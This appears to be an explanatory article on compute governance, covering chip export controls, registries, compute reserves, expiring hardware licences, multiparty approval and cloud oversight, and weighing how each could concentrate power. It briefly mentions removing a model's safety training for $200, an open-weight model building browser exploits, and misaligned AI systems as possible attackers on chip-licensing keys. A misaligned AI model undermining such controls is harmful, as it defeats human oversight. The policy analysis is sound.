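# Compute governance researchers on whether chip controls and monitoring concentrate power

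## What is compute governance, and who makes the case for it?

Compute governance is the use of computing power to observe, steer or restrict how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers usually count it in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A government practises compute governance when it bars the sale of advanced chips to a rival country, makes cloud companies report their largest customers, or gives academics time on a public supercomputer.

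The approach looks workable because advanced AI needs thousands of scarce chips that use a lot of electricity and that very few companies know how to make. An authority can find those chips, count them and decide who gets them. The same facts would help anyone who wanted to dominate AI. A government that can refuse chips to a reckless developer can also refuse them to a critic or a smaller country, and a regulator that receives reports of dangerous projects also learns what everybody else is building. Many of the warnings about concentration of power (a growing share of economic, political or coercive power in the hands of a few states, firms or officials) come from the people who propose compute governance.

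### The 2024 paper

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the case. Nineteen people wrote it, including five who worked at the AI company OpenAI, four at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit based in Oxford, and four at the University of Cambridge. Most of the others came from universities, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. According to a note on the first page, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer.

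OpenAI's share in the work is a reason for caution, since the company trains large models and was helping to devise rules for training them. Rules with high fixed costs tend to favor firms that can already afford to comply. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this concern themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, GovAI's summary of the paper, and write, "This suspicion is healthy."

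The affiliations have since changed. In undated profiles of the three lead authors, GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists him at RAND, the American policy research organisation, MATS's *Girish Sastry* describes him as an independent researcher, and the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* describes him as a doctoral candidate working on arms control. Sastry has left OpenAI, as have the other two OpenAI employees among the paper's eight primary authors. Miles Brundage announced his departure in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and GovAI's profile *Cullen O'Keefe* now lists him at the Institute for Law & AI.

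### Why chips, and not data or code

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and the human talent to combine them. A regulator could in principle act on any of these. Compute stands out partly because AI development depends on it so heavily. The compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because researchers had found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern known as scaling laws.

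In this debate, an AI chip is a high-end data-centre chip built for AI work. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim complains that people imagine the controls cover chips for tanks and rockets, which are closer to the ones in a washing machine. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

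They then name four properties that make this hardware governable. The first is *detectability*. Amazon had recently announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, at the time Nvidia's leading AI chip. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before anyone turns on the cooling. Building on that scale takes permits and a power allocation, and the result is visible from a satellite. Data and code leave no such trace. (A satellite photograph does not reveal what the machines are computing, though, and most large data centres mainly hold general-purpose hardware.)

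*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. It is still extending its control over hardware. In November 2026 it acted against Chinese firms that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips and rented them abroad instead (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). Exclusion is still imperfect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of computing hardware. Measured by power alone, that equals about sixty clusters of the size Amazon announced.

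*Quantifiability* means that compute can be measured, whereas there is no comparable way to measure a new algorithm or a researcher's talent. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that peak, 10^26 operations take about 94 million chip-hours, which cost about $520 million at $5.60 an hour, the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues use. They put the cost at "no less than $100 million", which is closer to the cost of the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4.

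The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. In early 2024 Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines made only by ASML of the Netherlands. Data and algorithms have no equivalent bottleneck. This concentration makes regulation easier, but it also means that a few firms, and the governments with authority over them, can already largely determine who builds the most capable AI, before anyone has passed a law.

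Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. The ratings are judgements, but the ranking seems right. It may not last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers reach any given capability with less compute each year. Controls may therefore affect when a capability spreads, and who has it first, more than whether it spreads. Regulators should still be able to reach the strongest models for as long as scaling keeps improving models.

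### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Control over compute gives an authority three capacities. The first is *visibility*, which means knowing who is building what. The standard example is a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of compute. Most AI developers rent their chips, and cloud companies already keep much of the necessary information because they bill by the chip-hour. They can sometimes tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for users without looking at the customer's data. A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage.

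*Allocation* means influencing who gets compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme of publicly owned compute that could support work on public health, clean energy or defences against AI misuse. Allocation also includes denying compute to some actors, and export controls are the main example.

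*Enforcement* means making people comply with rules. One proposal is a chip that communicates at full speed with a fixed number of approved neighbours and only slowly with anything else. Its owner could run smaller jobs as usual but could not efficiently join thousands of such chips to train a very large model. The chip, which did not exist in 2024, would rely on a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use.

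In practice the three run together. A cloud company that cuts off a customer for breaking a safety rule is using allocation to enforce, and it could not have caught the customer without visibility. Sastry and colleagues sketch twelve mechanisms in all:

| Capacity | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimating who has which AI capabilities from public information about compute; compulsory reporting of large-scale compute use; an international registry of AI chips; monitoring of workloads by methods that protect privacy |
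| Allocation | Favouring beneficial AI projects; redistributing access within and between countries; speeding up or slowing down AI progress as a whole; a joint international AI project |
| Enforcement | Limits on networking between chips; remote enforcement through the hardware; shared control over the start of risky training runs; usage limits that cloud companies apply |

These are illustrations, and the authors differ over "which of these, if any, would be desirable". They add that small design details could decide whether a policy does good or harm. So the paper can't fairly be cited as evidence that nineteen experts want remote off-switches in chips. But a government could still adopt the most intrusive items in the table and cite the paper's reasoning, because there is no agreed position to check it against.

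The authors call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that people can also use to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Heim and colleagues go a little further in their summary, writing that "some things are better ungoverned."

### The argument for acting in advance

Governments usually deal with harmful products by punishing whoever caused the damage, through fines or lawsuits. That works when the culprit can pay. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, no developer could compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit would be of little use. Despite the dangers of governing compute, Sastry and colleagues think prevention can be justified for harms of that size and for some threats to national security.

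The authors expect rules on how people use AI models as well as on training, but they doubt that rules on use alone would be enough, because a finished model is hard to keep track of. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the original did. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model, and a developer can publish them. The damage can also happen far from where the model runs, since a design for a new pathogen can be sent anywhere. Some models could be dangerous inside the company that made them, before release. These problems make it attractive to regulate the inputs as well, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with the precursors of chemical weapons.

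The argument applies only to harmful capabilities that come from very large training runs, and some will come from smaller ones. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Another group of researchers used $200 and a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Sastry and colleagues cite both cases and conclude that compute governance best suits risks from a small number of very large general-purpose models.

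Prevention also makes regulators harder to hold accountable. A regulator who blocks a training run is acting on a forecast, so there is no accident after which a court could establish what happened and who was at fault. Outsiders will struggle to tell a prudent refusal from a self-serving one.

### Chips and uranium

The paper discusses the nuclear precedent at most length. Miners extract uranium ore, processors turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants bring it up to the grade for reactors or, with more work, for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models of varying capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both end in something with peaceful and harmful uses. Inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades using serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits by the International Atomic Energy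 Agency. Similar records could track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips might be easier to monitor, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59.

The comparison is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that processes the raw material, which is data. Chips also emit no radiation for port detectors to pick up. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium, so a mistaken restriction on AI would probably forfeit more benefits. And the nuclear rules developed piecemeal over decades in response to international crises, and did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

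The most serious difference is that anyone can copy a model's weights, unlike enriched uranium. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. Once a model's weights are published, a person with moderate skill in machine learning can download them and skip the costly training stage, which is the stage the controls were meant to monitor. The authors infer that AI companies need strong cybersecurity and that governments need rules in place before dangerous weights get out. That follows, but it makes concentration of power harder to prevent. If a single leak can undo the controls, whoever runs them has a standing reason to watch every large training run and to keep the strongest models with the few organisations that can guard them.

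## How could monitoring and controlling chips concentrate power?

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance would centralise control over an increasingly important economic and political resource. They describe control over computing as "fairly widely distributed" at present, though they admit in a footnote that this is much less true of AI chips and large data centres than of computers in general. They warn, based on history, that centralised power can suppress dissent, entrench inequality and produce bad economic decisions. They also expect powerful actors, including corporations, to try to turn regulators to their own ends (regulatory capture). How serious these dangers are depends a lot on the mechanism used.

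### Records of who is computing what

The simplest form of monitoring is compulsory reporting. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their largest clusters and training runs. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. If cloud companies also report their biggest customers, a regulator can check what developers declare against what they rent. After an accident, the regulator can also trace a harmful model to the company whose servers are running it and have that company switch it off.

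A regulator with these reports would know more about the industry than any company in it. AI developers have become secretive about how much compute their best models took, and sometimes only a few employees within a company know the details a regulator might ask for. A competitor who learned them could estimate the cost of matching a model. A spy now has to break into each company separately, but could find the details for all of them in the regulator's files. Sastry and colleagues call such files "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". They add that a regulator's employee who moves to a competing firm, or to another country, could do similar damage without stealing anything. Either way, the reports could help spread the dangerous capabilities that the regulator wanted to contain.

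An international chip registry would track the hardware itself. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would enter every transfer in a ledger, and each chip would carry an identifier added during production. Auditors could then find out who had let a chip go astray. Secretly making unregistered chips would be very difficult, because so few factories can make advanced ones at all. (How to attach the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip was still an open question in 2024.)

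The finished registry would show how much AI computing power each company, university and state owns. Sastry and colleagues ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse it, and leave the question open. A government could look up which independent laboratories have enough chips to challenge it, and then tax, raid or threaten them. A country that exports chips could see which of its customers have no other supplier. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments already track many transactions, such as cash payments of more than $10,000 to American businesses, and that a registry could leave out small purchases. That exemption would protect somebody with a gaming computer, but a bad government might be more interested in a university or start-up with a few thousand AI chips, which would still be listed.

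Workload monitoring goes further by examining what the chips are doing. A chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions, so an inspector can't easily tell from the chip alone what a customer is doing. Giving the inspector the customer's code and data would reveal more, but the 2024 paper warns that crude monitoring could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. The paper favors methods that reveal less, such as a secure log on the chip that the developer later shows to inspectors, or a mathematical proof of how much compute a training run used.

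Some rules require more intrusive monitoring than others. A regulator can enforce a rule about the size of training runs with little more than billing and network records, which can show how large a job is and whether it is training. A rule about training data or safety tests creates pressure for much closer inspection. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies could not check what data a customer had trained on, or which safety tests it had run, without looking at the customer's code and data. Technology may make these checks less intrusive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify each other's data-centre AI work within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in the data centres and run the sensitive checks at a facility that both sides had verified.

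There is a decent case for tolerating some of this. During the Cold War, wrong estimates of Soviet missile numbers, known as the "missile gap", created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Governments that can't tell what a rival's data centres are for may make the same mistake. But this supports monitoring in both directions, because monitoring by only one side mainly gives that side an advantage.

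### Setting the pace of AI

A government that wanted to slow AI down could cap how many AI chips factories make each year. Sastry and colleagues expect such a quota to raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. But a quota alone would not let officials choose who buys the chips.

Under a *compute reserve*, a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out at whatever speed it considered safe. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already allows the government to put its orders ahead of everyone else's. In the paper's example, the reserve's managers would review the pace of AI every six months. If they decided that it was moving too fast for society to adapt, they might fill half of each order and hold the rest until at least the next review. Meanwhile, the held-back chips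 could render graphics or run less risky AI projects. The managers could also turn away large buyers they had not vetted. Countries would have a strong incentive to join, since the reserve could be the main or only source of advanced chips.

Compute governance researchers mention oil reserves, OPEC and central banks as precedents for a compute reserve. The comparison with central banks understates the power such a reserve would have. A central bank changes interest rates for the whole economy and mostly leaves commercial banks to decide who gets a loan. A compute reserve that vetted its customers would both set the general policy and decide who gets chips. An official could deny chips to one company without changing the general policy, and outsiders might attribute the denial to caution. Established AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a definition of "high-risk" that covered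 their competitors.

Sastry and colleagues concede that a reserve could give "excessive power" to its member states or to the individual officials in charge. They note that societies rarely let policymakers set the speed of an entire technical field, and don't say whether doing so would ever be wise.

A joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Countries would share the cost of a huge computing cluster and perhaps train the most advanced models there together. In one version, members would gradually increase their contributions as they saw others doing the same. Larger contributions from each member would make it less likely that anyone had a secret project of similar size. The project could pause if a member raised a serious safety concern.

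Supporters reasonably argue that a body answering to many elected governments has a better claim than a private company to make the decisions about advanced AI that will affect everyone. That advantage disappears if the wrong people get control of the body. The paper describes a CERN for AI as potentially one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and its worst case is a monopoly on AI in the hands of "an oppressive or illegitimate government". Such a government would need to take over only the single project, whereas it would have to take over or outcompete every developer if development were spread over several companies and countries. It also says that nobody agrees on how to govern such an organisation, and that existing proposals may not be good enough. That seems like a reason to settle the voting rules before building the cluster, because members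 will find it much harder to renegotiate once one of them has the hardware on its territory.

### Licences that expire

Remote licensing would build enforcement into the chip. Sastry and colleagues outline a scheme in which a small extra processor on the AI chip stores a digital certificate, signed cryptographically by the regulator to show that it is genuine. The certificate is valid for a limited period, so the regulator has to renew it from time to time, and the chip's manufacturer could handle the administration. Firmware updates can deliver new rules on what the owner may use the chip for. If the certificate expires or is invalid, the chip slows down or stops working.

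The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes much the same thing under the name "operating licenses" (CNAS 2024). It compares them to the product keys that unlock commercial software and says that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind. A regulator could decline to renew the licence of an owner who had acquired chips in violation of export controls, or of a user who refused legally required verification. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, a report on a policy conference, also lists licences that need periodic renewal among the speakers' proposals.

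Under such a system, whoever can refuse to renew licences has power over everyone who owns the chips. A government that wants to shut down a data centre normally has to act, for example by getting a court order, sending the police or cutting the electricity, and it may have no lawful way to shut down one abroad. Expiring licences make this easier because the government can simply let them lapse. The owner has to keep asking for permission, and an official who is slow, hostile or waiting for a concession on some unrelated matter can let the deadline pass.

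The system also gives power to the manufacturer that runs it. Sastry and colleagues observe that chipmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service. Anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the firmware might be able to disable computing infrastructure on a large scale, and the paper includes misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. The researchers acknowledge the "potential for the abuse of power" and think remote enforcement may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They also call the technology highly speculative. As of 2024, nobody had shown that it would withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip.

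### Shared control over the start switch

One way to avoid a single gatekeeper is *multiparty control*, in which a chip would begin a very large training run only after a set number of parties had cryptographically signed the request. These parties might include a national regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to open it.

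How this distributes power depends on the number of signatures. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that five parties each hold one key. If the rule is five out of five, a run needs everybody's consent, and any one party can block it. If the rule is three out of five, any three can start a run, and it also takes three to block one, since two refusals still leave three possible signatures. In general, if a run needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop it:

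| Signatures needed to start a run, out of five | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

Requiring more parties to approve a training run makes it harder for a small group to start a dangerous one, but it also makes it easier for a small group to block a useful one. Sastry and colleagues write that multiparty control could diffuse power, because no single developer could go ahead with a run that endangered everyone else. It could also "concentrate enormous power" in each party that holds a veto, and they cite earlier cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked the progress they were supposed to serve. The nuclear precedent is less helpful here, because keeping a warhead locked is nearly always the safe choice, whereas blocking a training run can deprive people of a useful medical or scientific tool.

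The arithmetic also holds only if the five parties are independent. If one government appoints three of them, a three-out-of-five rule lets it start or stop any run, as if it held the only key. A government that controls two has a veto under the four-out-of-five rule. Who appoints the key-holders therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Key-holders also need to know enough about a proposed run to judge it, which gives more people access to the trade secrets that make a regulator's files attractive to spies. The authors suggest that cryptographic proofs might let key-holders confirm specific facts about a run without seeing the rest.

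### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Much of this control would pass through the companies that own the data centres and rent out the chips. Heim and colleagues want these companies to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They give them four roles:

- As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft and attack.
- As *record keepers*, they store information about who used how much compute.
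- As *verifiers*, they check who their customers are and whether a customer's activity matches what it has declared.
- As *enforcers*, they limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Much of this is already ordinary business, and a cloud company can withdraw a customer's access at any moment without new hardware. The proposal covers only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so the authors expect it to have a limited effect on competition.

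Sastry and colleagues think cloud companies should ideally not decide who gets access to computing power, because they earn money by selling it. A company that turned away a reckless but rich customer would lose the sale, possibly to a competitor. The researchers suggest that regulators make the decisions and cloud companies carry them out.

That is harder when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm, as at Google, or close partners, as Microsoft was with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic when Heim and colleagues were writing. Both sides then profit from fast progress, and the researchers see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, licences for the cloud companies themselves and perhaps antitrust action against the closest partnerships. They give less attention to the opposite danger, that a cloud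 company which also sells AI models has a motive to be strict with customers who compete with it, and could use a duty to police them as a respectable excuse. They even encourage providers to write AI safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them, which would let the companies make the rules.

Sastry and colleagues write that cloud companies do not appear to have used their position for political ends so far, "though perhaps they will in the future". Governments have been less restrained about using cloud companies. In 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work when told to. Heim and colleagues cite both, and expect states to have strong incentives to misuse any access an oversight scheme gave them. They also note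 that the American power to regulate foreign cloud customers rests on a statute that applies only while the president has declared a national emergency, so permanent oversight would require keeping an emergency in force indefinitely.

### Refusing to sell chips, or controlling them after the sale

Export controls leave the chips themselves alone and restrict who can buy them. This has an advantage for civil liberties, because the exporting government doesn't need to know what anyone is computing. But governments can't reliably see how buyers abroad use chips, so Sastry and colleagues explain that the controls have to target whole countries and organisations. They block harmless scientific work along with dangerous projects, and can give researchers the impression that they are being targeted because of where they come from.

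RAND researchers looked for a way around this in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper published in January 2024 by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, including Heim. Longterm Wiki reproduces RAND's summary of the paper in *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper examines two mechanisms that could limit how people use American-designed chips, and how an attacker might defeat them. Its subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under the export-control categories for AI chips and the computers that contain them. With such an exemption, buyers who cannot have an ordinary chip could get one that restricts its own use.

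CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a similar choice between export controls on AI chips, which are hard to target well, and going without them, which could require intrusive surveillance. So it proposes exempting chips with built-in controls from new restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp coauthored, adds that chips that can report their location could make export controls more precise. It also lists tampering and chip owners' privacy as unsolved problems.

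A more detailed American proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, shows how the bargain might look to a buyer. It builds on the tiered export rules of early 2025, which the Trump administration has since withdrawn. Buyers in less trusted countries could still import up to 1,700 chips under a simplified procedure if the chips carried a new "High Security" certificate from the US government, but the limit for chips without the certificate would fall. Accepting the controls would therefore let these buyers keep the old limit but wouldn't raise it.

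Buyers would also be accepting open-ended controls. A refusal to sell is a single act, after which the buyer can look for another supplier. Controls in hardware "travel with" the chip, in the words of Sastry and colleagues, and keep working wherever it goes and whoever owns it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a design document on Yoshua Bengio's website, requires that nobody be able to bypass the controls without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers have "maximum flexibility" to change the rules without changing the hardware. Both requirements make sense for safety, since nobody can predict which uses of AI will turn out to be dangerous. But a country that fills its data centres with these chips is agreeing to rules that somebody else can change after the purchase.

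The pressure to accept this kind of control will probably grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens after a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. In the model, the cost of reproducing the capability falls, more people find it worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number a control regime will allow to have it. Denying access becomes harder as that gap grows, and governments that still want control will be tempted to exercise it through the chips they have already sold.

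## Does limiting who gets chips keep AI power in few hands?

Chip controls can concentrate AI power only if that power would otherwise have spread more widely, so it matters who already holds the chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that AI chips are much less widely spread than computers in general, and figures published since 2024 support this.

### Who holds AI compute

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, including Heim (2025), collected public data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China had about 15%. The American systems were equivalent to 850,000 H100s, and those in the European Union to 50,000.

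Ownership has also moved from governments and universities to companies, whose share rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine that cost about $200 million in today's money. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues still trust the split by country, which they checked against other data. They think the shift to companies may be larger than the dataset shows, because companies publish less about their systems.

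The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent out some of their chips, so other organisations use part of this compute. Epoch AI finds that the top AI developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, though it thinks their share could become much larger within a few years.

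Import data support the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Citing the same research, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

Most other countries have to rent computing power. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offer graphics processors to the public. They sort countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud AI compute. Only 30 countries had any such chips, according to a summary of the census in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes,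 2026). China had more cloud locations with graphics processors than the United States, but TIME reports that eight American locations offered H100s and no Chinese one did. The census leaves out private clusters. It may also make some countries look more independent than they are, since a data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo can belong to a company under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

### Taking chips away and handing them out

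Sastry and colleagues distinguish two ways a government could change this distribution. "Negative redistribution" makes it harder for particular countries to get compute, either because they are rivals or because they fail to regulate AI. One argument for it is that states may find it easier to agree on responsible uses of compute if fewer of them have a lot of it. "Positive redistribution" gives particular countries more compute, for example to reduce global inequality.

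Helping a country use AI chips takes much longer than denying it access to them. A government can quickly refuse an export licence, but chips are of little use to a country without enough electricity, cooling water and engineers. So the researchers suggest long-term training and finance, data centres that several countries share and, in the meantime, subsidised time on existing machines. They expect shared data centres to take years to make much difference.

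The researchers admit in a footnote that the two aims also conflict. A government would reasonably prefer AI chips to go to states that can prevent misuse and smuggling. But those states tend to be rich, so the preference will "disproportionately deny compute to less developed states". The researchers add that some poorer countries have capable regulators, and that richer countries should help the rest build their own. This conflict deserves more than a footnote, because a rule can have this effect without anyone intending it. A test of customs enforcement or data-centre security looks neutral, but poor countries will fail it more often.

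### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policy tries to limit how many states, firms or people obtain a dangerous capability. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, attacked this approach in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to a proposal to license the most advanced models, written in part by several people who later co-wrote the 2024 compute paper.

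Howard argues that if AI becomes enormously powerful, as his opponents expect, people with full access to the best models will have enormous power over those who have only a restricted product or nothing. The people who most want power will try hardest to take over the companies and agencies with full access, and everyone else will lack comparable tools to resist them. On this view, predicting that AI will be more powerful doesn't strengthen the case for control, because it also makes reserving AI for a few more dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite Howard's essay when they warn about centralised power.

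In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They think nonproliferation will be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so a government that persisted would need increasingly intrusive measures. In their view, the policy would also leave society dependent on a few suppliers, and one flaw or successful attack could then affect everybody at once. They prefer "resilience", which means strengthening defences for when a capability spreads anyway.

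Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Countries that can't afford to train a model can still adapt one of these. If rich countries restrict them and offer no supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. But he also wants chips to have monitoring features, to make openness safer. So someone can oppose restrictions on access and still support a good deal of compute governance.

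Howard's argument is strong against a regime in which a few officials choose who may have advanced AI, but weaker as evidence that openness would spread power. Publishing a model gives everyone the weights, but a company with a thousand times as many chips as another can run a thousand times as many copies and train the next model first. Five companies own 71% of the hardware, so open models alone would leave much of the imbalance in place.

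### What the researchers reply

The researchers first reply that AI compute was already concentrated before governments restricted it. This is largely true of countries. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 70% of the computing performance in their dataset at the start of 2019, more than three years before it imposed broad chip controls on China. They attribute the US lead to American companies' success in cloud computing and AI. Three of those companies held 68% of the world cloud market in 2019.

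It is harder to tell whether the controls have since added to the American lead. China's share of the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%. That pattern would be consistent with the controls having a large effect, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. Either way, the distribution would still have been uneven without the controls.

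Compute governance researchers also reply that some capabilities are too dangerous for everyone to have. Resilience works when defenders can keep up, as they often can with software flaws. It works less well against an engineered pathogen, if designing one takes days and developing a vaccine takes months. These researchers disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about how common such cases will be. The two sides disagree less about defence. Sastry and colleagues want governments to direct compute to protective technologies first, and suggest subsidising defensive uses of AI. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to publish defensive tools built with subsidised compute.

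The third reply is that compute policy can widen access. The National AI Research Resource is meant to do this for American academics, who struggle to outbid companies for chips. Sastry and colleagues note that recipients need staff who can use the machines, that publicly funded projects can be reckless too, and that many economists would rather give people money than goods. The small scale of public computing is a bigger problem. Public owners held only about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in 2025, and companies' leading systems were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 in the public sector.

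Cullen O'Keefe, one of the primary authors of the 2024 paper, tried to combine denial and sharing in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI development at home;
- to share the benefits of safe AI with other countries;
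- to coordinate, including through export controls, so that countries outside the group can't undermine the first two commitments.

This is a better offer than denial alone, because it gives excluded countries a reason to cooperate. But the countries that control the chips would still decide who was undermining the scheme and how much benefit to share, and a country that received cheap access to a model would depend on their goodwill. Giving recipients their own data centres, or votes on the rules, would spread power more than giving them access to finished products.

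### Why a tenfold gain helps both the leader and the follower

The critics are right that a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two ways developers gain from this. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer gets better performance from the compute it already has (the *performance effect*).

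Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 1,000 units of compute with today's methods. A large developer has 1,000 units and a small one has 100. Researchers then find better algorithms that do ten times as much with each unit, and both developers learn of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Developer | Compute it owns | Equivalent in today's methods, before the gain | Equivalent in today's methods, after the gain |
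|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Small | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The small developer can now build what only the large one could before, but the large developer has moved on to 10,000 and is still ahead by a factor of ten. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the large developer will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, whether useful or dangerous.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what a chip control achieves. If a control cuts a developer's compute by a factor of *k*, and efficiency doubles every *D* years, then the developer reaches a given capability later by

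delay = *D* × log₂ *k*.

With efficiency doubling every year, a tenfold cut in compute delays the developer by about 3.3 years and a hundredfold cut by about 6.6, so making the control ten times as severe adds only another 3.3 years. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay. It would be longer if the leaders kept their best algorithms secret, as they increasingly do.

A recent experiment shows how such a delay can end. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. That had previously taken considerable time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models. (The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome.)

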